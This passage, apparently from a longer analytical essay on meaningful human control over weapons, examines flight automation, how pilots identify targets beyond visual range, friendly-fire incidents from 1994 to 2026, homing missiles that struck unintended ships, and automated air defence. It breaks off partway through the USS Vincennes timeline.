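The F-22 has a simpler version of the system, which uses a minimum altitude set by the pilot instead of a terrain map. Counting saves requires judging what would have happened otherwise, and the authorities sometimes disagree. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 saves and Lockheed Martin only one. In one of the disputed cases, the system only sounded an alert, and the pilot pulled up manually.

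In flight tests that ended in 2010, the system carried out 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, which oversees much of the US fighter force. Lyons and colleagues write that the design goal was to prevent up to 98 percent of the kinds of crash in the historical record. The system depends on accurate maps and navigation. Only about two-thirds of the Air Force's F-16s had it when Popular Science asked. The published totals include successes but not any crashes the system failed to prevent, so they do not give a success rate.

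The F-35's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) is based on the F-16's. Lockheed Martin began installing it on the Air Force's F-35As in July 2019, seven years ahead of schedule, as the company announced in *Life Saving Anti-Collision Software Integrated into First F-35s* (2019). Host writes in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* that the system prompts the pilot first, takes over if the pilot does not respond, and then hands control back. The programme office expects it to prevent more than 26 collisions over the life of the fleet, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

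### Controlling the aircraft and controlling the use of force

When an F-16 pilot dives on a lorry in daylight, the flight computer moves the tail and keeps the aircraft within limits that engineers chose decades ago. But the pilot can see the lorry, recognise a family in the back and hold fire. The pilot in Ekelhof's example flies the same aircraft but cannot see the target. Replacing the flight computer with cables would greatly increase that pilot's workload without giving the pilot any more control over the decision about whether the compound was a proper target.

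Recent American tests have separated flying from the use of force more completely. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that AI agents flew 27 interceptions in the X-62, an experimental aircraft based on the F-16. Edwards Air Force Base's *Air Dominance Combined Test Force* reports that in July 2026 the Air Force fired a missile at a simulated target from the YFQ-44A, which has no pilot aboard. It also reports human oversight of the weapon release, though that oversight could still be nominal.

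Software that controls the aircraft sometimes affects the use of its weapons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, in the first Auto GCAS save, the software pulled an aircraft out of a strafing run, a diving attack with the aircraft's gun. It ended the attack to avoid hitting the ground and had no information about the target. Auto GCAS can interrupt an attack, but it cannot start one or choose a target.

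Of the four questions about an operator's control, flight automation affects time the most. Pilots who do not have to balance the aircraft or watch for a stall can give more attention to the target. Automation also helps them foresee the effect of weapons they aim by pointing the aircraft, because a steady aircraft is easier to aim. Their power to refuse hardly changes, since they can still hold fire or turn away within the aircraft's limits. Their knowledge of the target does not change, because the flight computer measures only the aircraft's own motion and Auto GCAS adds only a map of the ground.

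## How pilots identify targets they cannot see

A flight computer leaves the pilot more time to study the target, but a fighter 50 kilometres away is beyond visual range and appears only as a symbol on a display. Before firing, the pilot has to work out whose aircraft it is from several kinds of evidence, each of which can mislead.

### The evidence for an identity

The radar measures the distance, direction and closing speed of an echo, and the combat system joins successive echoes into a track. A track can rule out some types of aircraft. For example, an aircraft flying at 900 kilometres per hour is too fast to be a helicopter. A track can also show where an aircraft came from, if a radar detected it at takeoff. But friendly and enemy jets fly at similar speeds and heights, so speed and height don't reliably distinguish them.

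The pilot can then send an IFF query, a coded signal that a transponder in the other aircraft answers automatically. Older military modes return a number that anyone with the right equipment can copy. Newer ones encrypt the exchange so that only an aircraft with the current key can answer, which makes a valid reply strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. A missing reply is much harder to interpret, because the transponder may be off, broken or loaded with an old key, the airframe may block the antenna, or an ally may not have compatible equipment.

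Some radars can recognise a type of aircraft without any reply from it. One method uses the spinning blades of the engine, which add extra frequencies to the echo. If a compressor has 30 blades and turns 100 times a second, these frequencies are 30 × 100 = 3,000 hertz apart, and the radar compares that spacing with a library of known engines. The method needs a view into the engine, so it may not work on a target crossing from the side. It also can't show which side an aircraft belongs to when both sides fly the same type, as France and Iraq did with the Mirage F1 in the 1991 Gulf War.

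Pilots also get reports over data links. On Link 16, the radio network that NATO forces use, aircraft broadcast their own positions and identities. The network also carries tracks from other operators' radars, with the identities those operators assigned, which may be guesses.

A controller in a radar aircraft or a ground station can combine this evidence with flight plans and declare what the contact is. American crews use set words for the result. A "bogey" is unknown and a "bandit" is an identified enemy, but only "hostile" means the pilot may also fire under the rules of engagement. Those rules specify how much evidence and whose permission the pilot needs. They may require a controller's declaration, a visual check, or two kinds of evidence, and they usually allow fire at an aircraft that attacks or is clearly about to.

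In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former US Air Force pilot described the usual order of checks. A pilot first queries the other aircraft's transponder and, if no friendly reply comes back, flies closer to look. An aircraft that does not reply but is just flying along has shown no hostile intent, so the missing reply is not grounds to fire. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) also describes visual identification as standard across Western forces when other means fail.

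### Sensor fusion and mission data in the F-35

In older fighters, the pilot compared the radar screen, the warning receiver and the data link, and judged which symbols belonged to the same aircraft. In the F-35, an American stealth fighter, software does most of this work, which engineers call sensor fusion:

1. The sensors report what they detect. The radar gives position and speed, antennas in the airframe pick up other aircraft's radar signals, cameras detect heat, and data links bring in reports from other aircraft.
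2. The software tests which reports could come from the same object.
3. It merges those reports into one track, which is usually more accurate than any single sensor's.
4. It compares the evidence with stored descriptions and assigns an identity.
5. If something is missing, it can direct a sensor to look for it.

The pilot sees one symbol for each object. This saves a lot of work and can combine clues that a busy pilot would miss. But a mistake in step 2 can give one aircraft another's identity. Suppose the radar tracks a friendly jet 40 kilometres away while the antennas pick up an enemy radar signal from almost the same direction. If the antennas are accurate only to one degree, the signal could have come from anywhere within about 700 metres to either side of the jet. An enemy flying 500 metres to one side could therefore cause the friendly jet to be labelled hostile.

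The stored descriptions come from mission data files, which specialists prepare on the ground for each region. The American files come from a laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. According to the Pentagon's operational test office, the files help determine what the sensors search for and how the aircraft identifies what it finds.

A hypothetical entry in the file might describe an enemy radar that transmits between 9.4 and 9.6 gigahertz and sends a pulse every 80 to 100 microseconds. If the antennas pick up a signal at 9.5 gigahertz with a pulse every 90 microseconds, the software reports that radar. If an ally's radar has similar settings and the file omits it, the software may mislabel the ally's radar as the enemy's. An enemy can also keep some settings secret until a war starts, so no entry matches them.

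The people who write these files therefore share control over a missile shot, perhaps months before it happens. The pilot can't go through the file in flight. Bode and Watts would want the pilot to at least know the file's weaknesses, such as which local radars it confuses.

Sharing tracks can also make a single guess look like two independent findings. This can happen when one F-35 sends a doubtful identity to another, and the second sends it back as its own. To prevent this, designers have to make the system record where each report came from.

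### Why silence is weak evidence

Suppose there are 20 friendly aircraft in the area for every enemy, 5 percent of friends fail to answer an IFF query, and no enemy ever answers. One friend in the 20 will be silent, and so will the one enemy. Half of all silent contacts are then friends, although the system works for 95 percent of them. In general,

share of silent contacts that are friends = (friends × failure rate) / (friends × failure rate + enemies)

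The result depends on how many friends there are as much as on how well their transponders work.

| Friends per enemy | Friends that fail to reply | Silent contacts that are friends |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 20% |
| 20 | 1% | 17% |
| 20 | 5% | 50% |
| 200 | 5% | 91% |

These numbers are invented, but large ratios are realistic for a side that dominates the air. On the fourth day of the war with Iran, the head of US Central Command said that 200 fighters had taken part, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. At a 5 percent failure rate, ten of them would not answer a query.

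A second kind of evidence helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose 100 friendly and 100 enemy aircraft have not answered a transponder query, and a radar that identifies aircraft by their engines recognises 90 of the enemies but mistakes 10 of the friends for an enemy type. Of the 100 aircraft that the radar identifies as hostile, only 10 are friends. Suppose the pilot instead checks whether each aircraft is broadcasting on Link 16. If the electrical fault that silenced each friend's transponder also cut off its data link, the check excludes none of the friends, and they still make up half of the aircraft that look hostile.

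Drones and cruise missiles never answer either, so they reduce the share of silent contacts that are friends. If there are 20 drones for every 20 friendly aircraft, and one of those aircraft fails to answer, only one silent contact in 21 is a friend. A pilot who treats every silent contact as an enemy will then be right about 95 percent of the time. That makes the habit easy to form, but it endangers the friendly aircraft that fails to answer.

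### The two Black Hawks over Iraq, 14 April 1994

When sensor data is doubtful, pilots can fly close enough to look at the target. In 1994, two US Air Force F-15 pilots picked up slow, low-flying contacts on radar over northern Iraq, where the United States and its allies were enforcing a no-fly zone. The pilots flew past the contacts in clear daylight and identified them as Hinds, Soviet-designed attack helicopters that Iraq flew. The helicopters were two US Army Black Hawks. The pilots shot both down, killing all 26 people aboard. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) cites the case as a reminder that visual identification can fail.

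The Air Force's accident investigation found that the pilots believed no friendly aircraft had entered the zone before them that day. Their paperwork mentioned Black Hawk flights but gave no useful times or routes. On one IFF mode, the helicopters were sending the code for flights outside the zone, because nobody had told the Army crews to use a different code inside it. On the encrypted mode, the lead pilot received a friendly reply for about a second and then nothing, and investigators could not establish why.

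The crew of a radar aircraft was also watching the area and had earlier labelled the helicopters as friendly. But when the lead pilot reported the contacts, a controller on board replied that the screen showed nothing there. A few minutes later, the controller confirmed radar returns at that position but didn't mention friendly helicopters.

The lead pilot therefore expected Iraqi aircraft before he saw anything. He passed a few hundred metres from the helicopters at several times their speed. If he was flying 165 metres per second faster, he closed the last kilometre in about six seconds. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks on stubby wings, which made them look more like Hinds, and the pilots had received little training in recognising helicopters from above. The American flags on the fuselages looked small at that distance.

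The lead pilot called out Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman made his own pass and reported seeing two helicopters. The leader took this as confirmation that they were Hinds, but the wingman later said that he had not positively identified them. The same mistake can happen when two aircraft share data, if a doubtful label sent by one comes back from the other and is taken for a second identification.

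The pilots fired their missiles about eight minutes after the first radar contact. The helicopters were no real threat to the fighters, so the pilots could have waited at little risk and made another pass, or asked the controllers directly whether any friendly helicopters were flying.

This makes it hard to argue that seeing a target restores the control that pilots lose by relying on sensors. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a former Army officer, attributed the misidentification to an ambiguous sight, strong expectations and a wish to find an enemy. Pilots who get closer can see more, but they still have to interpret what they see. In this case, a working encrypted IFF exchange would have been better evidence than what the two pilots saw.

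### The three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. US Central Command announced that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the aircraft down by mistake, but did not specify whether the missiles came from the ground or the air. The Wall Street Journal then reported, citing three people familiar with early accounts, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) adds that only one F/A-18 was supposedly involved, and that the visible damage fitted an attack from the air.

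Unconfirmed video appears to show the F/A-18 attacking at close range under a clear sky. If it is genuine, the pilot was near enough to see an F-15E, a large twin-engined aircraft that allied crews had flown over Kuwait for decades. A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that he had no idea how anyone could make such a mistake, and that he could imagine one accidental launch but not three. His best explanation, which he found barely plausible, was that a ground controller had wrongly directed the pilot to the aircraft and the pilot had seen what he wanted to see.

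The Kuwaiti pilot had some reason to expect enemies. Kuwait was under attack by missiles and drones, an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers there the day before, and a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian bombers that week. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) lists what outsiders did not know, including which IFF modes the aircraft were using, whether they shared a Link 16 network, and how closely Kuwait's defences worked with the Americans. The article does not rule out a deliberate attack.

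IFF may not have helped. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* asks whether all three F-15Es failed to reply or whether something went wrong at the receiving end. If each aircraft had an independent 5 percent chance of not replying, all three would fail to reply only once in 8,000 times (0.05³). So if the pilot got no replies, a shared cause is much more likely, such as a wrong code in the whole formation or a fault in the F/A-18's equipment. In that case, querying a second or third F-15E would have given the pilot no new information.

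Nobody has published how long the pilot had to decide. One video shows an F-15E flying straight and level, which suggests there was time to move closer or call a controller. The F/A-18's display would not have prompted either check. It shows the word "shoot" when distance and movement put the target within the missile's reach, regardless of whose aircraft it is.

Little official information has emerged since March. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that data from the US Congressional Research Service list the three aircraft as losses to friendly fire. This confirms the type of loss but doesn't explain the mistake. Claims about the F/A-18's role still rest on unnamed sources and unauthenticated video.

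### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, December 2026

On 4 December 2026, a US Air Force F-16 pilot ejected off the coast of Oman. *US Says F-16 Fighter Downed Near Strait of Hormuz* (Lee, 2026) reports that the United States at first treated the loss as a probable Iranian missile attack. Iran denied this and blamed another American F-16. Two days later, US Central Command announced a preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". A full investigation is under way.

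Newsday's *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) points out that the military did not clarify whether anything had hit the F-16. On the same day, the Pentagon's chief spokesman said that "incorrect targeting" would replace "friendly fire" as the term for attacks by friendly units on American or allied forces. The new term covers both a pilot who mistakes a friend for an enemy and one who correctly identifies the enemy but aims at something else.

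Something like the latter may have happened here. Before the announcement, an official suggested to The New York Times that a second F-16 was aiming at an Iranian cruise missile but unknowingly locked onto the first F-16, which may have been chasing the same missile. La Jornada's *EE.UU. investiga si derribó su propio caza F-16 cerca de Irán* reports this account as one of several possibilities then under investigation.

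Radar may fail to distinguish a fighter from a missile it is chasing. A radar beam three degrees wide is about a kilometre across at a distance of 20 kilometres, so a missile and a fighter close behind it can both be inside the beam. Radar can often separate two objects by their speed, but a fighter chasing a missile may be flying at nearly the same speed. An unnamed American official told reporters that protecting ships means flying close to drones and missiles, "so it's hard to tell what's what", and that near-misses are common in the strait, according to IBTimes UK's *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (2026).

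If this account is right, the second pilot knew that a real missile was in the air and believed that the radar was following it. The pilot may have had little time, since a cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second covers 25 kilometres in 100 seconds. An IFF query on the locked target, or the other F-16's position on the data link, could have revealed the mistake. US Central Command has not said whether either was available or used. But a pilot who is sure that the target is a cruise missile has no obvious reason to check whether it is a friendly aircraft.

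### Whether a pilot who relies on sensors has meaningful control

Horowitz and Scharre's view that a pilot firing beyond visual range has meaningful control also appears in a CNAS article in the online forum Just Security. In the article's example, the pilot may have only seconds to decide, and computers guide the missile after launch.

These three cases test that claim imperfectly. The F-15 pilots in 1994 saw their targets, the Kuwaiti pilot probably did too, and the range in the December case is unknown. But the cases support part of the argument. If relying on sensors were enough to destroy control, going to look should have protected the people in the Black Hawks, and it did not. A pilot 50 kilometres away with an encrypted IFF system, engine recognition and a well-informed controller may know more about a target than one who flies past it at high speed.

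The claim is too general, though. A pilot with all that evidence would probably find out if the target were friendly. In the example with 20 friends per enemy, a pilot who has only an unanswered query would be about as likely to shoot at a friend as at an enemy. Both pilots make a conscious decision and rely on machines, but only the first has enough information to ensure that the shot is lawful, which is one of the article's own three components of meaningful control. Meaningful control beyond visual range therefore depends on the evidence available for each shot.

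The December case may present a different difficulty. If the pilot meant to shoot at a cruise missile, the pilot made an informed, conscious decision to attack the missile, not the F-16. The pilot would have controlled the decision but lost control of its effect, because the weapon system was following a different object from the one the pilot had decided to attack.

A defender of the claim could reply that people often make mistakes with things they control, as when a driver misreads a road sign but is still driving the car. This seems right about the F-15 pilots in 1994, who had several minutes, full power to hold fire, and controllers they could have questioned. They had real control but used it badly. The reply is less convincing for the pilot in the article, who has only seconds and cannot repeat a check or fly closer. The quality of that pilot's decision depends almost entirely on what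 the sensors, the mission data and the controller have already established.

According to the article, conscious, informed decisions should also keep people accountable. After the 1994 shootdown, the Air Force charged the wingman and five officers from the radar aircraft. It dropped the charges against all but one, a controller, whom a court-martial acquitted.

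## Weapons that find their target after launch

A missile may take most of a minute to reach a distant aircraft, and however good the pilot's evidence was at launch, the target keeps moving. A JDAM, which steers to fixed coordinates, would arrive where the aircraft used to be. Long-range missiles therefore carry a seeker, a sensor that detects the target again near the end of the flight. The missile then steers towards whatever the seeker has detected, which is usually but not always what the pilot meant to hit.

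### An air-to-air missile from launch to impact

NAVAIR's *Advanced Medium-Range Air-to-Air Missile (AMRAAM)* describes an American missile that 42 countries have bought. A long-range shot has four stages:

1. **Launch.** The aircraft's fire control system programs the missile's autopilot to reach what the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* calls a "homing basket", a region near the target from which the seeker should be able to detect it.
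2. **Inertial flight.** The missile navigates inertially, as a JDAM does without satellite signals, while the aircraft keeps tracking the target and sends corrections over a data link.
3. **Seeker activation.** When the target comes within range of the small radar in the missile's nose, that radar switches on and looks for an echo.
4. **Terminal homing.** The missile steers by the echo without help from the aircraft, and a fuze sets off the warhead close to the target.

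The missile's speed and range are secret, so this example uses round numbers to estimate the timing. Suppose the pilot fires from 46 kilometres at an aircraft approaching at 250 metres per second, and the missile averages 900 metres per second. The missile and the aircraft close at 1,150 metres per second and meet after 40 seconds. If the missile's radar can detect the target from 15 kilometres, it guides the missile for the last 13 seconds. The pilot therefore has at most 27 seconds after launch to influence the shot.

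Even in those 27 seconds, the pilot cannot call the missile back by ending the updates. It flies on to the last predicted position and switches on its radar there. The Air Land Sea Space Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025), which lists the code words American crews use on the radio, calls this a "cheapshot". If the updates stop ten seconds early and the target turns at once, it may be more than two kilometres from the predicted position. The missile may then find nothing or find a different aircraft.

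Some missiles can change target in flight. Saab advertises this for the Meteor, a European missile with a two-way data link, and Janes adds that another aircraft can supply the guidance. In principle, a pilot who learned in time that the target was friendly could use such a link to redirect the missile. In American code words, "cease fire" lets missiles in flight continue, while "hold fire" is an emergency order to destroy them, which works only if the missiles can receive the command.

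By the time an AMRAAM's seeker takes over, the pilot can normally no longer recall the missile. At close range, the pilot cannot recall it after launch, because it can use its own radar from the start.

Older missiles such as the Sparrow, which the AMRAAM followed, gave the pilot more power to call off an attack. They were semi-active, meaning they carried only a receiver and homed on the echo of the launching aircraft's radar. A pilot who had second thoughts could point the radar elsewhere, and the missile would lose its target. But to hit the target, the pilot had to keep the radar on it until impact, which meant staying within reach of the enemy's own missiles. Air forces gave up this means of recall when they adopted missiles that let the pilot launch and leave, but more of their pilots came back. Defense Industry Daily's *AMRAAM* counts avoiding "mutual kills", in which both aircraft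 are shot down, among the benefits of such missiles.

The seeker also has less to go on than the pilot had. It picks out an echo mainly by position and speed, and a small antenna gives it a blurred view. A radar beam's width in degrees is roughly

70 × wavelength / antenna diameter

The AMRAAM is 18 centimetres across. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, typical of such radars, its radar beam is about 12 degrees wide, or about three kilometres across at a distance of 15 kilometres. A friendly fighter two kilometres from the enemy could easily be inside the beam. Even if the seeker separates the two aircraft by speed, it cannot identify which is friendly.

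### How much three designs leave open at launch

A short-range heat-seeking missile usually leaves the least uncertainty at launch about what it will hit. The pilot points the seeker at an aircraft, waits for it to lock on, and fires. The missile follows that one hot object from the start. A flare may draw it away, but it does not search for a target.

An anti-ship missile has to search for its target because the ship will have moved by the time the missile arrives. The crew may know the ship only as a radar echo beyond the horizon. They load an expected position, and the seeker scans an area around it for an echo that fits its settings. If several ships are there, the seeker's settings and the ships' positions determine which one the missile hits.

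An anti-radiation missile homes on radar transmissions, typically from the radars that guide air defences. Its seeker matches signals against stored descriptions, much as an F-35 does, so the crew specifies a type of radar. American code words distinguish how much else the crew specifies. "Sniper" orders a shot at a type of radar at a known location, while "Slapshot" orders an immediate shot at a type of radar along a bearing, without a known distance. If the bearing is accurate to two degrees either way, the strip in which the radar may lie is about four kilometres wide at a distance of 60 kilometres. The missile could equally home on another radar of the same type in that strip.

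| Design | What the crew fixes at launch | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Locked on before launch | One object | Whether the seeker keeps hold of it |
| Anti-ship missile that searches | An expected position and a search area | Which acceptable echo in the area the missile hits |
| Anti-radiation missile | A class of radar, with a location or only a direction | Which radar of that class the missile hits, if any is transmitting |

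### The Atlantic Conveyor, 25 May 1982

During the Falklands War, two Argentine jets fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at a British carrier group north-east of the islands. At least one hit the Atlantic Conveyor, a container ship carrying helicopters and military stores. The official dispatch in The London Gazette (1982) records that the ships had a brief warning and took countermeasures. Twelve men died, including the ship's captain.

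A defence minister told the British Parliament that the ships had fired chaff, a cloud of reflective material that looks like a ship on radar. The missiles "failed to acquire a warship" but locked on to the Atlantic Conveyor at the edge of their search area (Hansard, 1983).

Brooks (2022), a former officer of the ship, reconstructed the attack in *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?* from the board of inquiry's report, ships' logs and witnesses. Brooks concludes that the pilots saw two large ships behind a small one on their radar and selected the largest, probably the carrier HMS Hermes. They fired from within 30 miles and turned away. The missiles flew at about ten miles a minute and needed three minutes to arrive. Their seekers would have switched on around five miles from the target, half a minute before arrival.

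By then the frigate HMS Ambuscade had fired chaff between the missiles and Hermes, which was firing chaff of her own. Operators on Hermes reported that the missiles had locked on to her. A lookout on her bridge saw one coming straight at the carrier before it swerved and hit the Atlantic Conveyor.

The container ship had no chaff launchers, and her side was facing the missiles. The plan had been to turn her stern towards them to give a smaller radar echo, but Hermes ordered her onto a course of 040 degrees. Brooks suspects the order was miscommunicated, because a turn *of* 40 degrees to port would have put her on 130 degrees, with her stern to the missiles. This explanation is plausible but can't be proved, and Brooks has a personal stake in the story.

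Other details are disputed. Admiral Woodward, who commanded the carrier group, thought the pilots had fired at Ambuscade, while the Ministry of Defence's *MOD sitrep from HMS Hermes* recorded that day that they had fired at Hermes. *HMS Coventry MV Atlantic Conveyor sunk* reports one hit and says little is known about the second missile. But the minister, Woodward and Brooks all say the missiles took the Atlantic Conveyor as a new target after the chaff.

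On these accounts, the pilots decided to attack the group and probably picked one ship in it, but they did not pick the ship that burned. Which ship was hit depended, in the last half minute, on British chaff, a British helm order and the shape of two hulls. The ship was carrying military helicopters to a battle, so it was very probably a lawful target, but that was luck rather than a result of the pilots' control. If a hospital ship had been in the same place, the missile could not have identified it from its radar echo.

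Five days later Argentina fired its last air-launched Exocet. The Royal Naval Association's *Missile attack misses British carriers* reports that the missile's radar picked up the frigate HMS Avenger, but chaff deceived it and it fell into the sea. (The dispatch in The London Gazette mentions "a number of" missiles that day, but by Brooks's count only one was left.) Decoys can save the ship that fires them, but the missile may then hit something else ahead of it.

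### The Jagvivek, 12 December 1988

Six years later, an American missile hit the wrong ship even though no decoys were involved. An F/A-18 from the carrier USS Constellation fired a Harpoon anti-ship missile, carrying no explosive, at an old hulk off Hawaii. The missile instead struck the Indian freighter Jagvivek and killed a crewman. Deseret News' *Navy missile accidentally hits Indian merchant ship killing 1* (1988) quotes the US Navy's explanation that the missile had passed close enough to the freighter's path for its seeker "to guide on it instead of the original target".

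The aircraft fired from beyond visual range of both ships, a Navy spokesman said in the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988), so the pilot could not have seen the mistake coming. The Navy relied on keeping other ships away. It had closed several thousand square miles of ocean, given four days' notice and broadcast radio warnings. It was also standard practice to search the area for ships before firing, but the spokesman could not yet confirm that anyone had done so that day.

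The freighter's captain gave a different account. He said that the missile range had told him what course to steer and, 40 minutes before the missile hit, had advised him that he was clear of the area. The Navy promised to investigate his claim. Nobody disputed that the missile had homed on a ship that no one had aimed at. Press reports also disagree on the ship's length, which Deseret News gives as 250 feet and the Los Angeles Times as 550. Deseret News calls the Harpoon supersonic, but the speed the Navy gave, 684 miles per hour, is below the speed of sound.

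At that speed, a Harpoon covers its nominal range of 65 miles in just under six minutes. A freighter making 15 knots moves about a mile and a half in that time, but more than 11 miles in 40 minutes. If the captain was right and nobody checked his position again, the range staff were relying on shipping information that was far too old.

### Why armed forces accepted these weapons

Armed forces kept using homing missiles despite these losses. The usual argument for them is that each missile flies for only a few minutes and searches a small area of sea or air where few other objects are likely to be. A crew that knows this can predict the result fairly well, even if it cannot recall the missile.

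The length of the flight matters more than it may seem. If a ship can steam at speed *v* and the missile takes time *t* to arrive without receiving updates, the ship may be anywhere in an area of

A = π(vt)²

so doubling the time quadruples the area. If other ships are scattered at random with a density *ρ*, the chance that at least one of them is in that area is

P = 1 − e^(−ρA)

The table applies this to a target with a top speed of 30 knots, using an invented density of one other ship per 500 square nautical miles.

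| Time until the missile arrives | Area in which the target may be (square nautical miles) | Chance that another ship is there |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 7 | 1% |
| 6 minutes | 28 | 5% |
| 20 minutes | 314 | 47% |
| 1 hour | 2,827 | over 99% |

A crew can almost ignore other ships when its missile flies for only three minutes, but not when the weapon searches for an hour. However, the formula assumes that ships are scattered at random. The Atlantic Conveyor was sailing with the carriers, so she was close to the intended target however short the missile's flight. The Jagvivek was in or near an area the Navy believed it had cleared. Both flights were short, but each missile searched an area where there was another ship.

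Limits on time and area are therefore part of human control over such a weapon. Once the crew can no longer recall it, the only protection for other ships is what the crew did beforehand, such as choosing where the seeker switches on, narrowing its search or looking again for other traffic. A time limit keeps the crew's information reasonably fresh and an area limit defines where they have to look, but neither helps much unless someone checks that area for other ships.

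This can be enough for Horowitz and Scharre, who do not require that operators be able to recall a weapon after launch. Bode and Watts want operators to be able to abort an attack, which an Exocet pilot could not do at any point during the missile's three-minute flight. Their demand would rule out many ordinary missiles if it applied up to the moment of impact. It is more reasonable for weapons that fly for an hour, because much more can change in that time and operators have time to respond.

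### Which older weapons were already autonomous

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon, read literally, covers an Exocet missile in its last half minute of flight, when the seeker selects a target without further human intervention. Most governments and scholars do not count it as autonomous, because a pilot first picked out a ship. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012, classes homing missiles as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that the seeker will find only the intended targets when it switches on. Under the directive, the label depends partly on how people use the missile, so the same Harpoon could be semi-autonomous over an empty sea but not in a shipping lane.

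The Harpy, an Israeli weapon, is the standard borderline case. It flies to an area, circles for hours, and dives on a radar whose signal matches one stored in its memory. Its users can launch it without knowing of any particular radar. Horowitz and Scharre count it as an autonomous weapon already in service. Some authors trace such weapons back to the homing torpedoes of the Second World War, which steered towards the noise of any ship's propellers. But submarine crews normally fired these torpedoes at a ship or convoy they had already found, so they are more like the Exocet than the Harpy.

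Other definitions of autonomy are much stricter. The British doctrine note of 2011 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand a commander's higher-level intent, which a Harpy cannot do. Autonomy should arguably also require a wider choice of targets. A Harpy cannot choose between a radar, a lorry and a group of people. It can attack only transmitting radars of certain types, which its users have already judged to be military.

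That judgement about the class of target does not account for the target's surroundings. An air defence radar emits the same signal in a field as it does beside a block of flats. Whether an attack meets the rule of proportionality depends on these surroundings, so somebody has to know about them before the attack.

Roorda proposes not calling weapons autonomous, because the word draws attention to the machine and away from the people who decide to launch it. He separates targets that staff have individually researched, such as a certain vehicle at a certain place, from targets that belong to an approved set, such as enemy vehicles of a given type. Under NATO's procedure, staff who come across a target of the second kind must gather more information before anyone attacks it. They cannot do this once a Harpy has been sent to hunt for an approved type of radar, so they would have to do equivalent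 work in advance for every place such a radar might appear.

Whether the crew has located the target before launch seems a better basis for distinguishing these weapons than the sophistication of the seeker. A crew that fires an anti-radiation missile at a radar it has located can check what is near it. The users of a Harpy can do this only for radars they already know about, and some radars move. A radar on a lorry travelling at 40 kilometres per hour can be 80 kilometres away after two hours, in a town that nobody has checked.

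## Air defence crews and automated engagement: Aegis and Patriot

An air defence crew waits for targets to come, unlike the users of a Harpy, who send it out to look for one. Some targets arrive within a minute of appearing on the radar. People are often too slow to stop a fast missile without help, so engineers automated much of the work in these systems decades before diplomats began to discuss autonomous weapons. According to Bode and Watts, at least 89 armed forces use air defence systems.

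### From detection to launch

An air defence system goes through five steps for each object that its radar picks up:

1. **Detect.** The radar sends out pulses and receives an echo.
2. **Track.** A computer turns the echoes into a numbered track and calculates its course, speed and height.
3. **Classify.** The computer compares the track with stored criteria, such as the speed and path of a ballistic missile. The computer or an operator then labels the track as friendly, unknown or hostile.
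4. **Rank.** The computer estimates which threats will arrive first. A missile 40 kilometres away flying at 800 metres per second will arrive in 50 seconds, so it ranks above an aircraft only 30 kilometres away that needs two minutes.
5. **Engage.** The system assigns a launcher, fires, and guides the missile towards the target.

Computers do the tracking in every modern system, but the operating mode determines how much of the rest needs a person.

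| | Manual | Semi-automatic | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the target | An operator decides it | The computer proposes it and an operator can change it | The computer assigns it and an operator can change it |
| Order to launch | The crew gives it step by step | An operator approves the computer's proposal | The computer gives it |
| If the crew does nothing | No launch | No launch | The system fires |

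Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that Patriot, the US Army's main system against aircraft and missiles, has only semi-automatic and automatic modes. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In both modes an operator can abort a missile in flight, but in automatic mode a crew that fails to intervene because it is distracted, confused or slow has in effect agreed to the launch.

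### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

Aegis, the US Navy's air defence system, combines a warship's radar, computers and missiles. On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, and entered Iranian waters during the fight. Iran Air Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the Vincennes hit the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

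The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs those minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded height (feet) | On the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | The radar detects the airliner, and an operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
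| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 | The crew sends the first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells its headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 | about 10,000 | The captain, Will Rogers, decides to wait |
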